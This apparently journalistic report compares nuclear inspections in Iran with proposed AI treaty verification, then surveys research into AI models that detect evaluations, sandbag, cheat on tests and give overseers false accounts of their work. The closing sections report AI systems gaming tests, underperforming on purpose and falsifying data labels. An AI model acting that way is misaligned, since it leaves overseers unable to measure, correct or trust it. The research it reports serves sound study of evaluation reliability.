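Breaking a seal on a container of uranium may do limited damage, because inspectors can weigh and analyse the contents. A gap in production records is worse. As an invented example, suppose inspectors use a camera to count the rotors (the spinning tubes of centrifuges) leaving a workshop that can make ten a day. The camera is off for 300 days, and when inspectors return, the owner shows them 1,800 new rotors. The workshop could have made up to 3,000, and the missing 1,200 could fill a plant the size of the Natanz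 pilot plant. The workshop's own records might narrow the range, but only as far as inspectors trust them. Switching the camera back on only lets inspectors count rotors made from that day onwards.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It also resumed applying the Additional Protocol and accepted cameras in its centrifuge workshops, which ordinary safeguards do not require. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol again and withheld the cameras' recordings from the IAEA. In June 2022 the agency's board criticised Iran's answers about the uranium particles, and Iran took down 27 cameras. The agency has since said that it lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production and would not be able to restore it.

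Iran could reasonably say that these cameras were part of a bargain that Washington broke first. That matters for deciding who is to blame, but it does not help inspectors estimate how many centrifuges Iran has.

### From the 2025 strikes to December 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The agency's November 2026 report, later published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA halted its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, answered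 that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November, the day the board adopted another resolution.

The IAEA had also not inspected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan when the bombing began. Iran told the agency about the plant on the day of the non-compliance finding, and the agency planned to visit it on 13 June, but the attacks began that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers targeted, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

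The larger worry is Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Natural uranium contains about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 60 percent lowers that ratio to 0.67, and enrichment to the 90 percent that bomb designers prefer lowers it to 0.11, so Iran had already removed more than 99 percent of the unwanted uranium-238. In June 2026 the agency warned that the uranium it could no longer verify would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, Shafaq News reported.

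Unlike the rotors, this stockpile could in principle be measured again, but the bombs may have buried or scattered some of it. If Iran presents 380 kilograms, the missing 60 might be under rubble or in another tunnel, and inspectors would face the same kind of gap that Iraq created when it destroyed its weapons in secret. This time, the governments that most want a complete record would have caused much of the damage to it.

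By February 2026 Iran had given inspectors access at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction at Karun, according to Newsday. In a letter that month Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the threats and attacks. A second war began on 28 February, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In September inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, and the board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such step in 20 years. In October Grossi told the Council that access was Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

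The IAEA's report of 13 November concluded that, without information and access, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Tabnak pointed out that this was not a finding that Iran had diverted anything. Grossi also conceded that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, and he proposed "technical and gradual measures" to bring the inspectors back, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

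Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). He is right that the attacks stopped the inspections in June 2025, but the attacks do not explain why Iran removed cameras in 2022 or left questions about Turquzabad and Varamin unanswered.

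Iran's other argument is harder to dismiss. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Tehran accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to Israel and the United States, and sees wartime inspections as a way to gather intelligence for the next attack. Iran has published no conclusive proof. But an inspector's report on where the uranium is would help anyone planning to bomb it, whether or not the agency leaked anything. In the superpowers' treaties, each side accepted monitoring partly because the other was equally exposed and neither expected it to lead to an air raid. Iran has no such assurance, so it has reason to hide its uranium even if it does not intend to build a weapon. Its refusal of inspections is therefore weaker evidence of a bomb programme than it would have been before 2025.

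At the start of December 2026, the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors. Eslami said on 29 November that Iran had no objection to letting inspectors back in everywhere, as before the war, but that the agency could not demand access "in the name of ensuring the continuity of knowledge" until it condemned the attacks.

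## What would states promise not to hide under an AI agreement?

Inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad even after Iran had moved its equipment out. A trained AI model leaves no comparable trace. Its owner can copy the file and carry it away, and an empty computer hall does not show what its machines were doing. Proposals for AI agreements therefore aim to measure what goes into a model, mainly specialised chips, electricity and the computations used in training.

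The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, has drafted a treaty on this basis. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the United States and China lead a coalition. Both versions ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computations and require governments to report runs above 10²² in advance. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many computations as the ban allows, so the ban would stop work that companies were already doing. Scher and colleagues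 accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

A milder agreement would need much of the same monitoring. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers one with no cap that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, so that neither country is taken by surprise.

### What outsiders could see

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model performs better. The usual measure of this work is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second, so 1,000 chips need at least 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to do 10²⁴ operations. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

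Scher and colleagues rated how much satellites and aircraft would help a foreign government find chip clusters of various sizes. The ratings are untested judgements. The power figures below assume 700 watts per chip and leave out cooling.

| H100 chips, or their equivalent | Power for the chips alone | Shortest time to reach the ban | Do satellites and aircraft help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | About 3 hours | Yes |
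| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Just over a day | Yes |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Somewhat |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | No |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | No |

The largest sites are hard to hide because they cover a lot of ground, give off heat and need their own substations. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and the transmission lines for loads of that size show up even in public satellite images. Burying the lines takes a long time, and the digging is visible from satellites. Aluminium smelters draw similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit smelters to check that none of them houses chips.

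A cluster of 1,000 chips, however, could cross the limit in two weeks, and satellites would be only somewhat helpful in finding it. The 1972 agreements mostly avoided this problem by limiting weapons that satellites could count. An AI agreement with a limit as low as MIRI's could not avoid it, so it would also depend on paperwork. Few companies make advanced chips, and their sales records for the past few years would show who bought them.

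Those records are already incomplete, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even without smuggling, the records would leave a gap like Iraq's. If they show that a country bought 500,000 chips and inspectors find 420,000, the other 80,000 might be in a hidden hall or in a scrapyard. The MIRI draft has two rules meant to stop this gap from growing. A broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's own agency certifies its destruction, and nobody may destroy chips unsupervised. START I treated missile canisters as full for a similar reason. Neither MIRI rule helps with chips that owners threw away before the treaty.

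Finding the chips also does not show what they are doing, because from outside, a hall training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions with an old model. The MIRI draft therefore puts inspectors, cameras and instruments for measuring power and network traffic inside the declared data centres. Operators would also declare what their chips had been working on, and the agency could rerun some of that work on its own machines to check the declaration. If the agency could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

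### The 1972 clause in the MIRI draft

Article X of both versions repeats the 1972 clause almost word for word, including its ban on "deliberate concealment measures". Scher and colleagues say they borrowed the language from the ABM Treaty.

The 1972 clause did not require either side to change its current construction practices. Neither version of Article X has this exemption, so ordinary buildings are lawful only because the ban is limited to "deliberate" concealment. The omission matters more for chips than it would have for missile silos, because silos lay in the open and a roof over one was unusual, while every data centre has a roof. Satellites can see only what is around the chips, such as the substation, the cooling equipment and the building work, so in practice the ban would apply to hiding those.

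The word "deliberate" also brings back the old difficulty of proving motive. If a company buries the power cables to a new site and says this protects them from storms, an accuser has to prove another motive, as the United States would have had to do with the Soviet shipyard covers. The INF Treaty and its successors dropped the word. Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty and New START as containing similar language, but they do not mention this difference in their notes on the article or explain there why they prefer the older test.

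Other parts of the draft partly make up for this. Article V of the website version requires governments to put every cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility within 120 days. They must keep a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. An undeclared cluster is a breach whatever its owner intended. The article also forbids anyone to conceal chips or split them up to avoid the rule.

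As written, though, the draft doesn't require a government to declare a new hall that has a substation and cooling but no chips, because the hall contains no cluster. The government could leave it off the register until it gave the required 14 days' notice that chips were on their way. Iran could lawfully leave the empty halls at Natanz undeclared for much the same reason. The draft leaves many details to annexes, which could close this gap.

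### Is hacking a national technical means?

Unlike the 1972 agreements, the website version of the MIRI draft defines NTM. The definition covers satellite, aerial, cyber and signals capabilities, imagery "including thermal", and other remote sensing. Naming thermal imagery is sensible because heat is one of the few things a data centre cannot easily avoid producing. With thermal imagery named, a government could no longer argue that heat sensors fall outside the clause.

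"Cyber" is harder to include than satellites, which observe from orbit, because an intelligence service that wants to know what a data centre is computing has to get into its network. Article X protects only NTM that a government uses in keeping with international law, and lawyers disagree about whether this kind of intrusion qualifies. If it does, a company that removes a foreign agency from its network may be interfering with verification. If it does not, the word "cyber" adds very little protection.

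Article XII of the draft makes the problem worse by letting governments use "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" as a last resort against a country that breaks the rules. An engineer who discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether it is there to monitor or to prepare an attack, so no government is likely to order its companies to leave it alone. Scher and colleagues, explaining Article X, describe NTM as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, and do not mention cyber means. Negotiators would probably settle on a similar definition.

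### Whistleblowers and 24-hour inspections

Scher and colleagues do not think NTM would be enough to catch every dangerous violation, so Article X also protects anyone who, in good faith, gives the agency or a member government credible information about hidden chips, secret data centres or false declarations. Employers may not punish them, and confidentiality agreements cannot stop them from speaking. Governments must offer them and their families asylum. Retaliation is itself a violation of the treaty.

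Iran's history supports relying on whistleblowers, since exiles revealed Natanz before the IAEA knew about it. Many people would also know something about a secret data centre, including the electricians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers it needs. But a whistleblower who stays in the country would depend for protection on the government that built the site. Asylum helps people who can leave, and a government hiding a site would probably choose staff who cannot.

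Tips and satellite pictures can lead to a challenge inspection, and each country can face up to 20 a year. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the meantime, other governments may watch the site, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave it. This improves on the IAEA's position in 1991, when Iraqi guards kept inspectors out while trucks removed the equipment.

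The two versions differ on who can block an inspection. In the website's version, a majority of a 15-member council can approve one, and no country has a veto. Scher and colleagues require consensus in a council that at first contains only the United States and China, so each could presumably refuse an inspection of itself. Their version partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification with all the data the agency collects. The two governments are more likely to sign an agreement with the consensus rule, but its inspections would work worst against them, the two countries with the most chips.

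### What would count as hiding, and what would states want to exempt?

No court or commission has interpreted a clause of this kind for AI. The table applies the MIRI draft's wording to some likely cases.

| Conduct | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Jamming or blinding a satellite that photographs data centres | Interference |
| Expelling a foreign agency from a data centre's network | Disputed, because of the word "cyber" |
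| Disguising a data centre as another kind of plant, or masking its heat | Concealment, if the accuser can show the purpose |
| Splitting a cluster into small groups to avoid declaring it | A breach of Article V, even if satellites could never have seen it |
| Tampering with the agency's cameras | A breach of the duty to accept monitoring, but outside the non-interference clause, which protects only NTM |
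| Ordinary roofs, encryption and network security | Lawful unless the purpose is to impede verification |

Governments would probably want the last row of the table written into the agreement. A sentence like the one from 1972 could exempt normal construction, and another could exempt the encryption companies use to prevent theft. Defining "normal" as of a fixed date would help, since SALT II showed how much a government can claim as "current" practice when no date is set.

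Military secrets are a harder case. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley summarises, compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are visible to satellites and easy to distinguish from civilian buildings. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it contains many commercial secrets. Daley puts AI clusters between the two. They are large industrial installations, but the same chips may serve a commercial product one hour and intelligence analysts the next.

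The MIRI draft offers no exemption for military clusters. The agency may adapt its methods to a site's sensitivity for national security, and its inspectors must protect secrets. An army would want more, such as a quota of uninspected chips, much as START I let each side encrypt the data from a few missile tests a year. But 1,000 uninspected H100s could complete about thirty forbidden training runs a year at full speed, or fifteen at half speed. A quota of 16 chips would pose little danger but would be of little use to an army.

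Inspecting the connections between military chips, rather than the work the chips do, might be a better compromise. Training a large model on many chips requires them to exchange data constantly at high speed, while running a finished model usually requires less communication. The draft already allows the agency to limit the speed of these links so that it can distinguish training from running a model. An inspector could then confirm that a military cluster was unsuitable for large training runs without learning what the army was using it for. This would depend on how reliably slow links prevent training, and the draft restricts research into new methods for training on scattered chips because it treats them as a threat.

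### A promise open to every country

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a multilateral AI treaty in which states would promise not to obstruct each other's national technical means (NTM) of verification. The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. In their count, non-interference clauses appeared only in treaties between two countries. They expect governments to keep control of some of the monitoring of electricity, chips and cloud services.

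A promise not to obstruct monitoring of computing power could give more countries a stake than the 1972 promise about satellites did. A country that manufactures chips or hosts large cloud companies can see for itself who is buying computing power, even if it has never launched a satellite. Defining obstruction would take some work. Shooting at a satellite is clearly obstruction, but a government that passes a privacy law may cut off foreign access to cloud records for good reasons.

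Andersson Sundén and colleagues combine the promise with a new inspectorate. A global network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud service use and whatever data operators volunteer. They want anomalies to trigger inspections automatically because governments have historically not demanded challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. This avoids the vote in the MIRI draft, but governments would supply much of the data, so a state that wanted to cheat would start by falsifying its power figures. NTM would be a useful check on those figures.

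The inspectorate would also struggle to hire people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect inspection rules to need continuous revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### Monitoring is also spying

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, again in Daley's summary, argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows a rival's compliance also shows its weaknesses. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors.

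Daley thinks AI sharpens the conflict. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks lie and which sites do military work. A rival's AI systems could also combine routine compliance reports with satellite images, hiring records and power data to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments.

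A government that expects this will release less data. Its rival then knows less about whether that government is complying and asks for more access, which makes the government more worried about spying. Daley argues that a technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

Under his remedy, which he calls filterability, monitoring equipment would report only whether a site complies, and the inspected side could check what the equipment had collected and kept. He concedes that nobody has shown this to work against a determined government. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but these tests fall well short of verifying a treaty. Filters also work only on data that the inspected side hands over, not on what a foreign intelligence service infers from its own satellites.

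The non-interference clause arguably escapes most of this objection. Satellites pass over data centres whether or not there is a treaty, so a government that promises not to blind them gives its rival little new access. In 1972 Moscow accepted satellites but refused inspectors. However, monitoring from outside misses small clusters and cannot distinguish training from ordinary use. An agreement that relied on the clause alone would reveal few secrets, but it could verify little beyond the absence of very large undeclared sites. That could still be useful for early warning, as in Daley's milder agreement, but much less so for a limit that 1,000 chips can break in 12 days.

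The MIRI draft gives governments another reason to fear monitoring, because its Article XII allows military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as one precedent. A register of every cluster and its location would also be a target list. Iran makes the same complaint about telling the IAEA where its uranium is. Large data centres are visible anyway, so the register would reveal most about small and military sites, which governments would most like to keep off it.

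Opponents could also use the remaining uncertainty to block an agreement. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which deciding how much risk was tolerable was a political matter rather than a technical one. Supporters of a test ban had to answer claims that a state could muffle an explosion in a large enough cavern. The effect was real, but opponents assumed the conditions that made it easiest to exploit. Opponents of an AI agreement can similarly always describe a hidden cluster slightly smaller than the smallest one inspectors can find.

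### Does AI fit a treaty that counts things?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, reject arms control as a model for AI. They argue that it is a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. A footnote explains that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote that section of the paper, with ideas from a conversation with one of the authors. They add that computing time, models, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings".

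They are right about use, since no satellite or chip count can show what somebody asks a finished model to do. The MIRI draft tries to stop dangerous models from being made because it has no good way to control them afterwards. But they overstate their case on chips and electricity. The same article lists chip-making tools, chip packaging and electrical generation among the industrial chokepoints that Washington could use to hold China back. A government that can track these things well enough to restrict them can probably also make a rough count of them.

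A better argument against counting chips is that the count becomes less meaningful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in four years, which would move it from a cluster that satellites can find to one that they cannot. This is why the MIRI draft also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. That ban is even harder to verify than the number of chips. Scher and colleagues admit that some of this research might need only a few people and ordinary computers, which satellites could not detect. A clause against interfering with satellites would not help verify that part of the ban.

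Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that a slowdown would help China catch up, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. The first point has some merit, but it also supports a strong concealment ban. If the United States already hides less than China does, it gives up less by promising not to hide.

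### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither quoted passage mentions verification. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that in November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these practices would not let either government see the other's models or data centres.

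The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement was not in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring from outside would be difficult, because no satellite can show whether an officer considered a strike or just approved what a machine had chosen.

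The incident channel is closer to the US-Soviet agreement of September 1971 on reporting interference with warning systems than to the ABM Treaty, which followed eight months later. An AI treaty is unlikely to follow as quickly. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

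American export controls also give China a reason to hide chips that is unrelated to dangerous AI. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing opposed them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If China declared all its clusters, it would have to list chips that reached it in breach of American rules, and Washington could use the list to find the smugglers. Iraq faced a similar choice in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared weapons in secret. To get a complete register, negotiators would probably have to promise that nobody will use it to enforce export controls. The website version of the MIRI draft contains no such promise.

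## Do AI systems hide things from the people who test them?

A register of chips would show where a country could train a model, but not what a finished model can do or how it tends to behave. Governments would depend on evaluations to learn that, and a model may answer differently when there are signs that it is being evaluated.

Claims that a model "hides things" can refer to four kinds of conduct. Suppose a developer gives a model hard mathematics problems and plans to restrict it if it scores above 50 percent.

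- The model may recognise that the problems are a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.
- It may behave differently as a result, for instance by following a rule that it would ignore in ordinary use.
- It may give wrong answers to problems it can solve, and so mislead the developer about its ability. This is sandbagging.
- It may make a false statement to the people overseeing it, for instance that it used no outside help.

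A model can recognise that it is being tested, cheat on the test, or hide things from its testers, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, it may recognise a test and not cheat, or it may cheat openly.

Much of the evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Overseers can search it for remarks about tests. The search misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down, and it picks up remarks that had no effect on what the model did.

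### Recognising a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In part of the work, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, over a stretch of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Over that stretch, the share of runs in which o3 identified an alignment test in its chain of thought rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

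OpenAI had not yet given o3 any safety training, and the model had not practised on alignment tests. In a follow-up that OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined why o3 had come to remark on tests, graders and oversight in its reasoning. It never mentioned alignment tests during tests of ability, so it did not simply see them everywhere. In one test, remarks about graders and oversight became more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase did not come from writing more. They suggest that thinking about how a task will be scored helps a model score well, so training may favour the habit in any capable model. They studied only o3 in depth, but OpenAI has also seen such remarks increase in more recent training runs.

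Later models mention tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model it released in September, gives figures from OpenAI's own simulations and from Apollo's tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), by the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen, compares six models in a test and in real use, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports its percentages. For Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the figures come from a system card quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

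| Model | Setting | Runs with signs of awareness | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, partway through training | Alignment tests | 20.6% | 2% at the start of the stretch |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | 41.1% | 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 |
| Six OpenAI models | A test of respecting warnings | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% in real use |
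| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audits | 43% | 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 |

The rows measure different things, so a model with 43 percent is not necessarily more aware than one with 41. Apollo's figure for Astra rose to 50.6 percent when the model reasoned at its highest setting. At Anthropic, an investigator used interpretability tools to read signals inside the network rather than relying on the text, and a second model scored how strongly those signals tied awareness of a test to a choice Claude made.

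*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

Making tests more realistic helps only for a while. OpenAI built its coding simulation from real tasks, then showed another model pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it could not tell them apart. Although the simulation was close to convincing, Astra still mentioned a test in nearly a tenth of the runs. OpenAI published *How we measure alignment* on 3 December 2026, and Infobae's account of it describes each generation of models as better at noticing artificial details. So a setting that one model treats as real may look staged to the next.

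### Behaving differently because of it

Hsu and Arnesen found that models behaved worse in a test than outside it, though the usual worry is the opposite. In their test, an agent (a model that carries out a job in many steps) met a warning or restriction partway through its work, and passed if it complied. All six models did worse in the test than at similar moments in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

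Much of the gap seems to come from what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed in its reasoning that the test was about respecting warnings, it passed 61.3 percent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its surroundings, it passed 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a planted instruction. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

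The test cases were only roughly matched to real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the headline figures in the Astra system card, where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around warnings in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Both rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when it was told that a test measured agents' behaviour, according to an informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs without that statement and in 7 percent with it. The statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. An inspector who saw only the 7 percent would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. But the experiment was a few days'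 work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic researchers suppressed one internal signal associated with being in a test in an earlier Claude model, according to a system card quoted in a forum thread by Ivanov. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, which suggests that the signal was reducing misbehaviour. Even with the signal suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally did, so the hidden misbehaviour was limited.

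Safety reports often omit how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. cheema criticizes the Claude Mythos 5.2 card for reporting how often awareness of a test influenced the model's choices, but not in which direction or by how much. Anthropic's written guidelines allow Claude to point out that it may be in a test, but ask it to behave consistently whether or not it is, so the influence on its behavior is what matters by the company's own standard.

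Suggesting that a model is being monitored can have a similar effect, even without mentioning a test. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by researchers in India on ten models, most of them older or smaller than the ones above. The researchers gave each model everyday dilemmas and a rule to set aside some value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when the prompt suggested that somebody might monitor their answers. The gap, averaged over 32 values, ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

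### Underperforming on purpose

Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test designed to elicit sandbagging. The model reads that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment, and the testers check whether it then does badly on purpose. Late in the stretch of training they studied, o3 did so in 1.7 percent of runs, while the version OpenAI released did so in 10.8 percent.

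Another version of the experiment reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment. Remarks showing awareness of the test increased over training only when the model had a reason to score badly. This is some of the better evidence that the behaviour responds to incentives. However, the prompt stated that the model was in an evaluation and described the consequences of a high score. Most tests do not give the model this information.

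Evidence of unprompted sandbagging is weaker. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz suspects it in GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the earlier Astra. Some of the model's scores on biology tests fell slightly, and two experts found it weak at thinking of threats, while another outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the model recognised the tests and did less well, "whether or not that was a conscious choice". He may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations. OpenAI had also changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, and a model that refuses more could score lower. The evaluators' results could also differ because they ask different questions.

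### When the conduct spoils the measurement

In June 2026, METR, an American organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR ran the model on its software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

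| How METR treated the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure |

When a model cheats on the hardest tasks in a test, it looks ordinary if those attempts count as failures and brilliant if they count as successes. Leaving them out removes the evidence that would have shown how capable the model is. Doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

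METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The cheating was not necessarily hiding, since a model can exploit a bug openly. But it destroyed the information METR wanted, and METR could see that without determining the model's purpose. The INF Treaty's test of effect works in much the same way.

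Measured rates of cheating also depend heavily on who runs the test. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 has an 11 percent chance of cheating on CheatBench, a set of tests by the Center for AI Safety, compared with 78 percent for xAI's Grok. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives Opus 5.5 a rate of 4.1 percent in tests by the company Gray Swan, where GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. In peralice's unfinished benchmark, the rate for Opus 5.5 was about 30 percent. The rankings may be informative, but a rule that set a maximum rate of cheating would have to name the test.

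### False statements to overseers

Apollo spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra. One task simulated research on the welfare of AI models and asked Astra to label data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or failed to correct them. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs when the prompts explained that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI models. Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often mentioned that it was in a test.

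Some false statements by AI systems can mislead a careful reader. peralice first thought the grading software had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in its code differed in important ways from those it had reported.

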